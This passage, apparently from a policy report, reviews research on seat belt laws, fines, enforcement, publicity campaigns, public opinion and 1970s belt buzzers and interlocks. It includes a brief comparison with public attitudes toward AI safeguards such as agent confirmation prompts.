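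The results also depend on how states are weighted. The main model gives Delaware and California equal weight. When Anderson and colleagues weighted states by population, the standard method showed a statistically significant fall of 3.6 percent after upgrades, but the newer method did not confirm it. Population weights seem better for estimating lives saved nationally, and they reduce the influence of small states, where a few crashes can swing the death rate.

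Other researchers' estimates vary about as widely as those from these models. The study in Insurance Journal credited upgrades with a 7 percent reduction in driver death rates up to 2003. Harper and Strumpf's 2017 study, summarised by The Journalist's Resource, covered 2000 to 2014 and found almost no effect, with 0.22 fewer deaths per 100,000 people. They suggest that the benefit may have faded as cars and roads became safer. Safer cars and roads would reduce the number of deaths an upgrade can prevent, but not necessarily the percentage. A fall of 2 to 4 percent is compatible with most of the estimates, and is much smaller than a 10-point gain in belt use would suggest.

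### Fines and the chance of a ticket

Nichols and colleagues also studied fines, using data from every state between 1997 and 2008. Raising a fine from $25, the median, to $60 went with 3 to 4 points more belt use, and raising it to $100 went with 6 to 7 points. Each additional dollar mattered less than the one before. For belt use among people killed between 1997 and 2002, their equation was

gain in percentage points = 1.21 × (√new fine − √old fine)

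which gives 3.3 points for an increase from $25 to $60 and 6.1 points for an increase to $100. Few states had fines above $100, so the equation says little about them.

Houston and Richardson had reached a similar result in 2005 with data from 1991 to 2001. According to Nichols and colleagues, Houston and Richardson estimated that a $25 fine raised belt use by 3.8 percentage points compared with no fine, separately from the effect of the type of enforcement. Cohen and Einav, however, found that the size of the fine had no significant effect. Their model includes a constant for each state, so it estimates the effect only from changes within states, and the median fine stayed at $25 for years.

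A simpler comparison avoids some of this difficulty. Between 2000 and 2008, 26 jurisdictions raised their total penalty, including fees, by at least $5. Their average penalty rose from $39 to $70. Belt use among people killed in crashes rose by 9.1 percentage points in those places, and by 6 points in the 24 states where penalties fell or barely changed. The difference of about 3 points is in line with the equation, but some of the places that raised penalties also tightened enforcement.

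In 2002, for example, Washington State switched to primary enforcement, publicised a ticketing drive and raised the fine from $86 to $101. Belt use rose significantly, but nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the extra $15.

In theory, a driver who weighs the cost of going unbelted should care about the fine multiplied by the chance of getting it. A $25 fine with a 4 percent chance of a ticket each year costs $1 a year on average, and so does a $100 fine with a 1 percent chance. To separate the effect of fines from the effect of ticketing, a researcher has to measure both. Fines are in the statute books, but Nichols and colleagues had ticket counts for only two weeks a year, during the national ticketing drive each May, and considered them too unreliable to estimate the effect of enforcement. If states with high fines also ticket more during the rest of the year, some of the apparent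 effect of fines is due to the extra ticketing.

The states with the highest belt use did tend to have everything at once:

| | Ten states with highest use | Ten states with lowest use |
|---|---|---|
| Average observed use, 2007–2008 | 94.0% | 71.7% |
| States with a primary law | 9 | 3 |
| Average fine | $52.63 | $24.67 |
| Median fine | $25 | $25 |
| Tickets per 10,000 residents in the May drive | 23.0 | 13.4 |

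The medians are identical, so a few states with very high fines must account for the difference in the averages. A result that depends on so few states could easily reflect something else about them.

Nichols and colleagues warn that police may hesitate to write tickets when fines are too high, which would cancel part of the effect of raising the fine.

Having a fine seems to matter more than its size. An early study by Campbell and colleagues, cited by Nichols and colleagues, found that primary laws raised belt use by about 38 points when fines were in effect, but by 23 points when police could only give warnings. For the most stubborn drivers, fines may not be enough. In a North Carolina survey of persistent non-users, 62 percent said no fine would make them buckle up, and the same share said they would do so if a violation put penalty points on their license.

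NHTSA now cautions that higher fines may raise belt use less than these studies found, because belt use was lower when the studies were done. It also cautions that higher fines may do little without effective enforcement and publicity.

### Britain's law of 1983

Britain made wearing front-seat belts compulsory nationwide at the end of January 1983. About 40 percent of drivers wore belts shortly before the law, and more than 90 percent did within a few months. No American state in Cohen and Einav's table had a comparable increase. Hawaii came closest, with belt use rising from 33 to 73 percent under a primary law.

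British police could enforce the law directly. Tison, Williams and colleagues (2011) report in *Determining the Relationship of Primary Seat Belt Laws to Minority Ticketing* that every country with a belt law except the United States had primary enforcement. Primary enforcement can't fully explain the contrast, since Hawaii and New York had it too. Britain also started with a higher rate of voluntary belt use, so fewer people had to acquire the habit.

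In the first year of Britain's belt law, hospitals received 15 percent fewer patients from road crashes, and 25 percent fewer needed admission, according to the CDC. The law applied everywhere at once, so researchers could not compare regions with and without it, and Britain also introduced new breath-testing rules for drink-driving in 1983. Belt use rose so much and so suddenly that there are few explanations other than the law. It is less certain that the law caused the fall in injuries, because casualties vary from year to year and other policies affect them.

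### Risk compensation

Sam Peltzman, an American economist, argued in 1975 that drivers who feel protected take more risks, a hypothesis known as risk compensation. Such drivers might go faster or follow more closely, shifting some of the danger to pedestrians and cyclists. John Adams, a British geographer, used this argument against Britain's seat belt law. He compared countries with and without belt laws and concluded that the laws had not produced the promised fall in road deaths.

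Comparing whole countries has the same weakness as comparing states at a single moment, because countries differ in much more than their belt laws. A better test of whether belt laws make drivers more reckless is whether deaths rise among people outside cars, whom belts can't protect.

Some studies did find such a rise. Cohen and Einav cite Harvey and Durbin's study of British casualties after the 1983 law and Evans and Graham's study of American states. Cohen and Einav reproduced the pattern when they left out the state constants. When they added the constants and used only changes in belt use due to the laws, the effect on people outside cars was too small to distinguish from zero. Anderson and colleagues found the same in their main models up to 2019. Wagenaar and colleagues' finding on rear-seat passengers also supports this reply, because reckless driving would have endangered those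 passengers too.

A few results still suggest the opposite. One of Cohen and Einav's equations associated primary laws with about 9 percent more deaths among people outside cars, a result they could not explain. In three of four population-weighted models, Anderson and colleagues found a significant rise in these deaths after states upgraded to primary laws. These results could be due to chance, since the studies contain many estimates and pedestrian and cyclist deaths are few enough to fluctuate widely.

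Even if the increases in deaths outside vehicles are real, they are smaller than the reduction in deaths inside them. During the period Cohen and Einav studied, about 35,000 people a year died inside vehicles and 5,000 outside them. If every state had adopted a primary law, a 6 percent reduction inside would have meant about 2,100 fewer deaths a year, while a 9 percent increase outside would have meant 450 more. Risk compensation on that scale would cancel about a fifth of the gain. The added deaths would also be among people who had no part in the decision, which a count of total deaths does not show.

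### Unequal enforcement

Opponents of primary laws have long feared that police would use them to harass Black and Hispanic drivers. New Jersey, the second state to pass a belt law, chose secondary enforcement for this reason, and most states followed, partly to win enough votes. Of the 49 state belt laws, 39 began as secondary.

Tison and colleagues, in research for NHTSA, compared tickets before and after upgrades in four states. The share that went to minority drivers hardly changed:

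| State | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | 11% | 10% |
| Mississippi | 55% | 53% |
| South Carolina | 38% | 37.5% |
| Tennessee | 13% | 13% |

Earlier studies found that the share of tickets going to Black drivers fell from 12 to 5 percent in Louisiana and from 27 to 26 percent in Maryland. Tison and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence the upgrades had led to racial profiling.

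Their evidence addresses only part of the opponents' concern. A constant share of tickets can hide existing discrimination, because police may already have been ticketing some groups too often under the secondary law. Since the number of tickets rose substantially after every upgrade, a group that already received a disproportionate share would get many more tickets afterwards, even if its share stayed the same. Ticket data also leave out stops that end with a warning or a search but no ticket, and many complaints about profiling concern such stops.

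A fair test also has to consider who was unbelted. In Maryland, belt use before the upgrade was several points lower among Black people than among white people. Afterwards it was 93 percent among Black people and 91 percent among white people, yet Black people's share of tickets fell by only one point. On these rounded figures, tickets per unbelted Black driver rose by about a fifth or more relative to tickets per unbelted white driver. This is a reason for concern, but it doesn't prove bias, because the ticket and belt counts may not cover the same places.

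The pattern was different in the seven states that Tison and colleagues studied most closely. Among people killed in crashes there, belt use rose from 28 to 32 percent for Black victims and from 35 to 44 percent for white victims. Because belt use rose less among Black victims, a steady share of tickets is less suspicious.

Racial and ethnic groups differed more in how likely they thought a ticket was than in how often they reported getting one. In the District of Columbia, 42 percent of Black respondents and 14 percent of white respondents thought an unbelted driver was very likely to get a ticket. In California, the figures were 71 percent for Hispanic respondents and 45 percent for white respondents, though 13 percent of each group said they had received one. Tison and colleagues suggest that this stronger expectation of enforcement helped raise belt use among minority drivers. If so,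 part of the law's benefit for these drivers came from their greater fear of being stopped.

Supporters reply that secondary enforcement gives little protection against a biased officer, who can always find another reason for a stop, such as a broken tail light or a missed turn signal. Many of the people the objection is meant to protect also favor primary laws. In a national survey that NHTSA published in 2008, 74 percent of Hispanic and 67 percent of Black respondents supported them, compared with 62 percent of white respondents. When Florida upgraded to a primary law in 2009, it tried to address the concern by requiring police departments to adopt plans against racial profiling. Of the 13 states that upgraded between 2000 and 2009, it was the only one whose law did so.

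## Publicity campaigns and public opinion: trials and surveys

Publicity campaigns don't require police stops, so they avoid the main objection to primary enforcement. Governments and safety groups relied on them heavily before the first American belt laws, and researchers tested them with some care.

### The cable television trial

The most careful test took place in an American county of about 230,000 people, where 13,800 households received television through one of two cables. The system existed for market research, so an advertiser could show a commercial to the homes on one cable and not the other. Robertson, Kelley and colleagues (1974) used it to test messages about seat belts in *A controlled study of the effect of television messages*.

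Cable A served 6,400 households and Cable B served 7,400, with no visible demographic difference between the two groups. From June 1971 to February 1972, Cable A carried seat belt messages 943 times, or about three and a half times a day, and Cable B carried none. A national campaign on that scale would have cost about $7 million.

During those months and through March 1972, observers at 14 places in the county recorded passing drivers' belt use and license plate numbers. The researchers used motor vehicle records to find the drivers' street addresses and determine which cable, if either, served each home. The observers rotated among the sites and did not know that their counts were related to television.

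Belt use did not differ significantly between drivers from the two groups of households. Both groups used the same roads at the same time, so news stories, weather and local policing could not have masked a large effect. The trial also did not rely on drivers' own reports of their belt use. It measured the effect of sending messages to a home, whether or not the driver was watching, but a government that buys airtime cannot ensure that drivers watch either.

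### Other attempts at persuasion

Broadcast campaigns in whole towns did no better. In 1971, radio and television stations in two California towns ran seat belt announcements, heavily in one and moderately in the other, while a third town had no campaign. Fleischer (1972), in *An experiment in the use of broadcast media in highway safety*, concluded from 22,000 vehicle observations and 2,000 telephone interviews that the announcements had little effect on belt use or attitudes.

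These stations had donated the airtime, and some people thought a better-made campaign would succeed. Motorists Information Inc., a company formed by the car industry, tried to run one. Bigelow's *Review of Programs Designed to Encourage Use of Safety Belts* (1979), written for NHTSA, describes how the company tested its messages on audiences, paid for carefully chosen airtime and spent about $900,000 in southeast Michigan over nine weeks in 1977. The company's observers checked more than 42,000 cars at 224 randomly selected intersections. The National Academies' *Overview of NHTSA Passenger Car Campaign* puts the gain in belt use at 4 to 5 percentage points. NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found no significant change in their own counts, though these counts covered fewer places.

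Two seat belt campaigns ran in the Winchester district of southern England in the six months from October 1979, using television, radio, newspapers, posters and leaflets. Half of a random sample of voters knew about them. Observers checked belt use in cars entering car parks in Winchester and in Salisbury, a comparable city outside the campaign area. Before the campaigns, 35 percent of Winchester drivers wore belts. Use rose slightly in some groups afterwards, but the gains did not last.

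The British government thought its national campaigns had done much better. David Howell, the transport secretary, told Parliament that £7.8 million of publicity between 1971 and 1980 had raised average belt use from 14 to about 32 percent (Hansard, 1981). Britain had no law requiring belt use in those years, so a law can't explain the rise. But there was no comparison group, and use might have risen anyway. William Rodgers, an earlier transport secretary, had told Parliament that use normally fell again after a campaign ended, though nobody had measured how fast.

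Howell's claim and the disappointing trial results could both be right. A rise of 18 points over nine years averages only 2 points a year, and a trial lasting a few months could easily miss a gain that small. But even if publicity caused the whole rise, two-thirds of people were still not wearing seat belts at the end of it.

The campaigns may have used the wrong argument. The chance of a crash on any one trip is tiny, and Bigelow cites research suggesting that people would wear belts more if they thought about the risk over a lifetime of driving. In *Evaluation of the Effect of Perception of Risk Messages* (1983), Waller, Li and colleagues tested several messages meant to change how people saw the risk, including one on the physics of a crash. Participants came to three meetings, received a message at the second, and made 15 telephone calls to hear it again before the third. Two control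 groups heard about exercise and the heart instead.

Observers recorded belt use as participants arrived and left and found no effect from the messages, though people who heard about belts became more likely to name accidents as a major health problem. The groups were small, however, with a target of about 40 people each, and a separate belt campaign was under way in the same community.

*Effectiveness of a Text Message Intervention Promoting Seat Belt Use* (Suffoletto, Pacella-LaBarbara and colleagues, 2022) reports a better result from a more recent trial of 218 young adults who did not always wear a belt. A randomly chosen group received automated text messages for six weeks. At the end, 41 percent of that group said they always wore a belt, compared with 20 percent of the control group. Repeated messages to individuals may work better than broadcasts, but the trial did not observe belt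 use directly, and participants who received the messages may have overstated theirs because they knew which answer the researchers wanted.

### Campaigns that advertised tickets

In the 1980s Canadian police turned to high-visibility enforcement of seat belt laws, often for about a month at a time. Police could use this method only where a law required seat belt use. Ontario had passed such a law in 1976.

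The National Academies collected the results in Ottawa and in Elmira, a small city in New York State that copied the method a year after the state's law took effect:

| Campaign | Before | At its peak | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa, first campaign | 58% | 80% | 70% after six months |
| Elmira, November 1985 | 49% | 77% | 66% after two months |
| Elmira, April 1986 | 66% | 80% | 60% after eight months |

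The gains were several times larger than those from persuasion, but they faded quickly. Ottawa lost 10 of the 22 points it had gained within six months, and Elmira lost 11 of its 28 within two months. After its second campaign, Elmira lost more than that campaign had added, though seat belt use was still 11 points higher than at the start.

Repeating the campaigns helped. In a second Ottawa study, three bursts of enforcement raised belt use from 66 to 84 percent. Use slipped after each burst, but the next burst raised it a little higher than before. Belt use hardly changed in the comparison cities, which were Kingston for Ottawa and Glens Falls for Elmira.

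Quebec applied the method province-wide in 1986. Police wrote three to four times as many tickets as before, and the province spent about $1 million Canadian on advertising. Surveys found that 53 percent of people wore belts in 1985 and 86 percent in 1987. Quebec also rewarded people for wearing belts, with small gifts and entry into a lottery, so enforcement may not account for the whole increase.

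North Carolina adopted the Canadian method in 1993. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) describes a five-year statewide program that combined police training, visible ticketing, public education, and counts of belt use before and after. The program's name, "Click It or Ticket", was also a warning to drivers. Other states copied the program, and by 2003 most were running month-long campaigns under that name, typically in May and November.

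American results depended heavily on the type of law. In the mid-1990s NHTSA supported demonstration programs in 12 to 20 states. After an average of five waves of enforcement, belt use had risen by 16 to 17 percentage points in states with primary laws but by only 5 to 6 points in states with secondary laws, according to the National Academies. Drivers had less reason to fear the advertised ticket under secondary laws, which let police ticket them for not wearing a belt only after stopping them for another offense.

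The average gain across many campaigns is smaller. Automotive Fleet's *High-Visibility Enforcement Campaigns Reduce Risky Driving Behaviors* (2022) reports on an NHTSA review of 80 studies on belt use, speeding, drunk driving and phone use, which found that belt use rose by an average of 3.5 percentage points. Campaigns like Elmira's were unusually intense and began when fewer people wore belts.

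### Why the threat of a ticket worked

Most people already believed what the persuasion campaigns told them. In a 1978 Hart Research survey quoted by Bigelow, 72 percent of Americans disagreed that accidents were too unlikely for belts to be worth the inconvenience, yet only about one driver in seven wore a belt at the time. People complained mainly about the belts themselves, and advertisements about survival did not make them more comfortable. Forty-three percent said comfort needed the most improvement, while only 13 percent said safety did.

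A ticket was also a much more immediate risk than a crash. In the first week of ticketing in Elmira, police wrote about 143 tickets per 10,000 residents. Road crashes caused about 3.5 million injuries a year in the United States in the late 1970s, or roughly 3 per 10,000 people each week. On these figures, an Elmira resident was nearly 50 times as likely to get a ticket that week as to be hurt on the road. Drivers who gave little thought to their lifetime risk of injury could still care about getting a ticket.

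Belt use changed mostly where and when police were watching, as we would expect if fear of a ticket was what mattered. During Ottawa's daytime enforcement in 1987, use among people leaving bars late at night stayed at about 61 percent. In Halifax, Nova Scotia, police instead ran night checks near bars. Belt use among bar patrons rose from 54 to 63 percent, while daytime use stayed at 86 percent. In Moncton, which had similar night checks, daytime use rose too, so the effect can sometimes spread to other times of day.

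Few of these drivers had to pay anything. Police in Nova Scotia mostly gave verbal warnings, and police in Elmira gave only warnings for four of the five weeks of enforcement. Being stopped, or expecting to be, may have been unpleasant enough to get drivers to buckle up, but the possibility of a fine probably made the warnings more credible.

Puerto Rico's experience supports this. Belt use was very high just after a wearing law took effect there in 1973. The legislature then replaced fines with warnings for the first two offences, police cut back enforcement, and by late 1974 use had fallen to about 7 percent. A large publicity campaign combined with police warnings raised it to about 25 percent in 1975, and the return of fines, with somewhat more enforcement, brought it to 33 percent. Enforcement then declined again, and belt use fell back to 7 percent despite continued publicity in 1976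 and 1978.

The gains faded quickly, which also fits this explanation. If the campaigns had convinced people that belts were worth wearing, their effect should have outlasted the police checks. Instead, many people seem to have stopped wearing them once they no longer expected to be caught. Some of the gain lasted for months, perhaps because a few weeks of practice made belt use a habit for some drivers.

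### What these evaluations cannot separate

None of these studies compared "belts save lives" with "you will be fined" under the same law and with the same budget. Most of the persuasion trials took place where people could legally ride unbelted. The enforcement campaigns combined a law, policing and advertising, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the messages alone.

The campaigns also differed in intensity. The cable television campaign would have cost about three cents per American at its estimated national price. Elmira spent 26 to 31 cents per resident on advertising in each campaign, about three times as much after adjusting for inflation, over three weeks instead of nine months. Spending alone doesn't explain the difference in results, though, since the expensive Michigan campaign gained 5 points at most.

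It is also hard to say how much advertising adds to the effect of ticketing. In May 2002 NHTSA compared ten states that ran the full Click It or Ticket campaign with others that had enforcement but less paid advertising. This comparison can show whether advertising makes enforcement more effective, but not what advertising would achieve without enforcement. *Using media to impact health policy-making*, a systematic review, raises a similar problem with the evidence from Nevada's campaign, where media coverage was one part of a larger package.

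The effect of the best-known American advertisements is even harder to assess. A campaign starring the crash-test dummies Vince and Larry began in 1985 and received more than $337 million in donated media time and space in its first six years, according to AEF's *Seat Belt Education (1985-Present)*, an advertising industry account. But 31 states passed belt laws between 1984 and 1987, so we can't tell from the rise in belt use in those years whether the campaign contributed to it.

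Persuasion may still have helped indirectly, by making laws easier to pass. Ontario's intensive campaign before its seat belt law raised use only from 15.5 to about 17.5 percent, but Bigelow reports that some later believed it had made the law more acceptable. The National Academies describe a similar belief about American education programs in the early 1980s. Both beliefs are plausible, but they rest on the impressions of people involved, not on comparisons with places that had no campaign.

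### Opinion before and after belt laws

American belt laws began without strong public demand. In a February 1975 survey by the Highway Users Federation, 41 percent favored state laws requiring belt use and 49 percent opposed them. A year later, the polling firm Yankelovich, Skelly and White surveyed 1,815 households for the carmakers' trade association. Among drivers, 30 percent said a belt law with enforcement would be acceptable and 64 percent said it would not.

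Opposition did not always mean that people would disobey. When interviewers in the 1976 survey asked drivers for their own reaction to a possible law, 40 percent said it would make them wear a belt. Another 35 percent thought it would infringe their rights, but only 8 percent said they would break the law or feel like breaking it.

Americans were happier to put the burden on carmakers. In the 1978 Hart survey, 48 percent wanted the government to require manufacturers to develop automatic crash protection, while 25 percent wanted it to encourage people to use their belts. The Transportation Research Board describes this as a two-to-one preference for automatic protection over policies that force people to wear belts, but the question, as Bigelow reproduces it, offered encouragement as the alternative, not force. The result shows that people doubted persuasion, but it is not evidence that they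 rejected compulsion.

The question also made the automatic option look easy. It opened with the statement that only about 20 percent of Americans used belts, and it left out the cost of the new equipment. On a separate question, 58 percent favored the government's plan to require air bags or automatic belts in new cars. By the end of the interview, after people had heard more about the equipment, support had fallen to 52 percent.

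In NHTSA's 2008 survey, majorities of white, Black and Hispanic Americans supported primary enforcement, a stricter policy than the one most drivers had called unacceptable in 1976. According to the National Academies, belt laws still had little support among the public or officials around 1980, which suggests that much of the change in opinion came after the first laws.

One reason could be that belt laws are less of a burden on people who already wear belts. In the Hart survey, 68 percent of frequent belt users favored the automatic protection rule, compared with 58 percent of all respondents. If a law makes people buckle up and they get used to it, they have less reason to resent it. But the polls used different questions, decades apart, and a new generation had grown up with belts in the meantime, so they can't show how much of the change in opinion the laws caused.

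### Motorcycle helmets as a test

American motorcycle helmet laws did not become secure, which suggests that passing a law is not enough to create support for it. States began adopting them in 1966, under pressure from a federal rule that could cost them highway money, and more than 40 had them by the end of 1969. Most motorcyclists disliked the laws but were not yet organised. Motorcycle magazines then helped opponents find one another, and a group called A Brotherhood Against Totalitarian Enactments spread from California to other states.

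Several years of helmet laws had not won over motorcycle riders. In 1975 the federal government moved to penalise three states without full helmet laws. Congress responded in 1976 by removing the power to impose such penalties, and within about two years 27 states had repealed or weakened their laws.

This revolt came from a committed minority, so it is weak evidence of what most Americans thought of helmets. But it shows that a law can lose political support even after years in force. Helmet laws may have fared worse than belt laws partly because they affected a small group with its own magazines and clubs, while belt laws affected nearly everyone and gave few people a reason to organise. Even so, belt laws were vulnerable at first, and four states repealed theirs. Public support may follow a law, but only if the law survives long enough and people find it easy to live with.

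### Worry about AI and willingness to bear a cost

Americans in 2026 are worried about AI. In an AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8 percent said it was developing too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) compared five surveys and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in each. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 73 percent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

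These questions measure how concerned people are, but not what they would give up to reduce a risk. The 1975 belt survey shows how different the two can be. In that survey, 41 percent favored a law, but only four in ten of those supporters, or about 16 percent of the public, also favored a $25 fine for breaking it, even though enforced laws later changed behavior the most.

A useful poll on AI safeguards would therefore have to mention the burden they place on people. A poll on confirmation prompts from AI agents could tell people roughly how many more prompts they would face in a day and ask whether they would still want them. Provenance labels and event logs burden the public less directly, so people may be readier to support rules on them, much as Americans in 1978 preferred new duties for carmakers to another appeal to wear their belts.

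## Trials of interlocks and reminders in cars

A warning device in a car works on every trip, unlike an advertising campaign or a police checkpoint. In the early 1970s American carmakers fitted cars with a buzzer and then an interlock. NHTSA saw both as stopgaps until passive restraints arrived. From January 1, 1972, the agency let carmakers choose between passive restraints and a warning system, and nearly all chose the warning system.

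### How the devices worked and how drivers got around them

The 1972 system relied on a sensor in the retractor, the spool that a belt winds onto. If a driver put the car in forward gear while the belt of an occupied front seat was still wound up, a light flashed and a buzzer sounded for at least a minute. The sensor could not detect whether anyone was wearing the belt, so a driver could silence the buzzer for good by knotting the belt to keep it from winding back, or by buckling it and tucking it behind the seat.

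The interlock, which NHTSA required on cars built from August 15, 1973, closed this loophole. The engine would start only if the driver sat down first and then latched the belt or pulled it out more than four inches. It would not start if the belt was already buckled when the driver sat down. The 1974 models also had a new one-piece lap and shoulder belt, so the interlock was not the only change.

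Owners could still disable the interlock permanently, usually by unplugging the seat sensor. They could also get around it at each start by buckling the belt behind their back, hooking it to the door handle or starting the engine without sitting on the seat.

### The rental car trial

The Transportation Research Board found only one NHTSA-funded study from before the interlock rule that compared buzzers with interlocks. In that study, described in *Effectiveness of Safety Belt Warning and Interlock Systems* (Cohen and Brown, 1973), researchers equipped Hertz, National and Avis rental cars in Fayetteville, North Carolina, with four systems in turn from September 1972 to January 1973. A counter in the trunk recorded each engine start and each time someone pulled out the belt, and interviewers questioned drivers when they returned the cars.

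| System | Drivers interviewed | Trips with belt use | Said they wore the shoulder belt on most short trips | Would disconnect the system in their own car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 152 | 23% | 3% | Not asked |
| 1972 light and buzzer | 300 | 51% | 7% | 30% |
| One-piece belt, light and buzzer, order check | 287 | 49% | 63% | 34% |
| The same with an interlock | 94 | 56% | 78% | 33% |

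All three devices raised belt use, but the differences among them were not statistically significant. On this evidence, the interlock was hardly better than the buzzer, although the one-piece belt got many more people to wear a shoulder strap.

The trial had weaknesses even as a test of rental cars. It tested the systems one after another, with different drivers for each, and those who got the interlock already wore belts more often in their own cars. The counter also recorded whether the belt was pulled, not whether the driver wore it.

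### What happened in cars that people owned

Cohen and Brown list earlier studies of the 1972 buzzer in private cars, which had conflicting results. Ford found belt use of 54 percent among owners with the buzzer and 29 percent among owners without it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found 18 percent with the buzzer and 16 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ford also found that use was about 17 percent lower among people who had owned their car for three months than among those who had owned it for one month.

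A larger count by Leon Robertson in 1975 supported the pessimists. According to the Transportation Research Board, observers at 138 sites in six areas, from Los Angeles to Washington, found belts in use by:

- 23 percent of drivers in 1972 cars without a reminder
- 25 percent in 1972 cars with the buzzer
- 28 percent in 1973 cars, which all had the buzzer
- 59 percent in 1974 cars, which had the interlock

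The buzzer had raised belt use by 28 percentage points in the Fayetteville rental cars, but by only 2 points in these 1972 cars. The Transportation Research Board attributes such contradictions partly to ownership, because people are less likely to disable a device in a car that isn't theirs. Owners also have good reason to tie a knot in the belt to silence the buzzer, since they would otherwise hear it for years rather than for a few days.

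The rental trial therefore made the buzzer look much better than it was. It also could not show how the interlock would fare over time, because nobody kept the car for long. The interviews were a better guide than the counters. A third of the drivers who tried the interlock said they would disconnect it in their own car, and about a third of owners later did.

Westefeld and Phillips (1975), in *Safety Belt Interlock System*, followed private cars in 19 cities with curbside counts and license plate checks, as Perkins and colleagues later did. Over 1974, belt use was about 67 percent in interlock cars and 28 percent in 1973 cars. But this average hides a steep decline, which a follow-up study traced into 1975:

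| Month | 1974 cars (interlock) | 1973 cars (buzzer) |
|---|---|---|
| February 1974 | 76% | 27% |
| June 1974 | 75% | 28% |
| October 1974 | 51% | 28% |
| February 1975 | 48% | 22% |
| June 1975 | 43% | 20% |

In telephone interviews with 2,226 drivers of 1974 cars, 33 percent said someone had disabled their interlock, and another 13 percent said they sometimes or usually fooled it. Nearly a quarter of the drivers still had a working interlock but wanted to get rid of it, and most of them said they hadn't got around to it.

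Faults gave even drivers who were willing to wear belts a reason to disconnect the interlock. Nine percent of drivers reported that the car would not start after they had fastened the belt. Problems of all kinds became more common as cars aged, affecting 17 percent of those who had driven their car for up to six months and 26 percent of those who had driven it for 15 to 18 months.

Belt use also fell with discomfort, from 75 percent among drivers with no complaints about it to 35 percent among those with the most. That comparison is partly circular, however, because one complaint on the researchers' list was having bypassed the interlock due to discomfort.

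### A milder device with better results

Cars of the 1975 model year had different devices because the rules changed partway through the year. Some had the full interlock. For a short period, carmakers disconnected the part that blocked the starter but kept the order check and a light and buzzer that stayed on until the driver buckled up. Later cars had a light and buzzer that stopped after four to eight seconds.

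Westefeld and Phillips (1976), in *Safety Belt Interlock System Usage Survey*, asked owners which device their car had on delivery, what had happened to it and whether they wore a belt:

| Device on delivery | Wore a belt | No working warning by the interview | Fooled the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interlock | 50% | 36% | 12% |
| Continuous light and buzzer with order check | 70% | 20% | 16% |
| Light and buzzer for 4–8 seconds | 33% | 4% | 0% |
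| None | 24% | – | – |

The short warning still worked in nearly every car but had little effect. The interlock was the hardest to ignore, but so many owners disabled it that belt use was lower than with the continuous warning. Observers also counted belt use among some of these drivers on the road, and the devices ranked in the same order.

A simple equation shows how much disconnection mattered. If k is the share of owners who keep a device working, u is belt use among them, and u₀ is belt use among everyone else, then

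overall belt use = k × u + (1 − k) × u₀

A more insistent device should raise belt use among owners whose device still works (u), but it may lower the share of owners whose device still works (k). For the continuous warning, k was 80 percent and overall belt use was 70 percent. If owners without a working device wore belts at the same 24 percent rate (u₀) as owners whose cars came without one, u was about 82 percent.

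Only 52 percent of interlocks were still intact after an average of 10.7 months. Another 12 percent of the cars had a milder warning, and the rest had nothing. Even if every owner with an intact interlock had worn a belt, overall use would have been only about 67 percent, less than with the continuous warning. If those owners had worn belts at the 82 percent rate, overall use would have been 57 percent. On these assumptions, disconnection explains about 13 points of the 20-point difference in belt use between the two devices.

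The remaining percentage points may reflect differences between the buyers, who were not assigned cars at random. Owners who disconnected the system were also probably more reluctant than average to wear belts. If they wore them less than 24 percent of the time, disconnection explains more of the gap.

### The ban of 1974

Complaints began as soon as the 1974 models went on sale. In an October editorial in a trade magazine for managers of company cars, Bobit (1973) reported "the largest group of complaints since the elimination of the front vent window". The interlock, which Ford had promoted as an alternative to air bags, was a nuisance even to drivers who only wanted to warm up the engine or move the car in the driveway, because they had to fasten the belt first.

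Law professor Jerry Mashaw says Congress received more letters complaining about the interlock than about the "Saturday Night Massacre", President Nixon's removal of the Watergate prosecutor. *When New Seat Belt Laws Drew Fire* (Roos, 2020) reports his remark but gives no count of the letters. The 19-city interviews also found that 59 percent of drivers viewed the interlock unfavorably and 36 percent favorably. Even among those who usually wore both lap and shoulder belts, 41 percent disliked it.

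In October 1974, Congress barred NHTSA from requiring an interlock or any buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. Belt use in 1974 cars had already fallen by 25 percentage points, and it fell by another 8 by June 1975, so the ban can't have caused most of the decline. Still, about half of the people in those cars were wearing belts when Congress acted, compared with 28 percent in 1973 cars.

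For cars built after February 1975, NHTSA required a light that came on for four to eight seconds at every start and a buzzer that sounded for the same time if the driver was unbelted. The Transportation Research Board found no empirical justification for that duration.

Belt use was even lower in later models. Automotive Fleet reported that the 1977 federal count that found 29 percent use in 1974 cars found 24 percent in 1975 models and 21 percent in 1976 models. In *Automobile Seat Belt Use After the Interlock*, Robertson (1976) had already called the gains in the newer cars "extremely modest" compared with what air bags and belt laws together could achieve.

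### Testing what the law still allowed

Researchers tested the short warning only after it had become the rule. For *Effectiveness of Various Safety Belt Warning Systems*, Westefeld and Phillips (1976) modified 818 rental cars at the Phoenix airport so that each had one of six kinds of warning or, in the control group, none. Observers recorded belt use as customers returned the cars between August and December 1975.

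| Warning | Wore any belt |
|---|---|
| None | 14.5% |
| Light and buzzer, 4–5 seconds | 12.8% |
| Light and buzzer, 7–8 seconds | 14.3% |
| Light and buzzer, 7–8 seconds, with order check | 16.6% |
| Continuous light, 7–8 second buzzer | 13.5% |
| Continuous light, 7–8 second buzzer, with order check | 23.5% |
| Flashing continuous light, 7–8 second intermittent buzzer, with order check | 23.0% |

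The eight-second warning that met the federal standard made almost no difference. With it, 13.1 percent of people wore both lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8 percent without any warning. Only the two systems that combined a continuous light with an order check did significantly better than no warning.

The likely reason is that each feature blocked a different way to avoid the reminder without wearing the belt. The order check kept drivers from turning off the light by leaving the belt buckled behind the seat, and the continuous light kept them from just waiting eight seconds for it to turn off.

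The Phoenix trial has the same limitation as the Fayetteville trial, but it is more severe because inspectors checked each returned car and the researchers counted only those in which the device still worked. The results therefore estimate u, belt use with a working device, but give no information about k, the share of owners who would keep it working. Even so, they show that a warning could raise belt use without blocking the engine or sounding for more than eight seconds.

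### Longer reminders return

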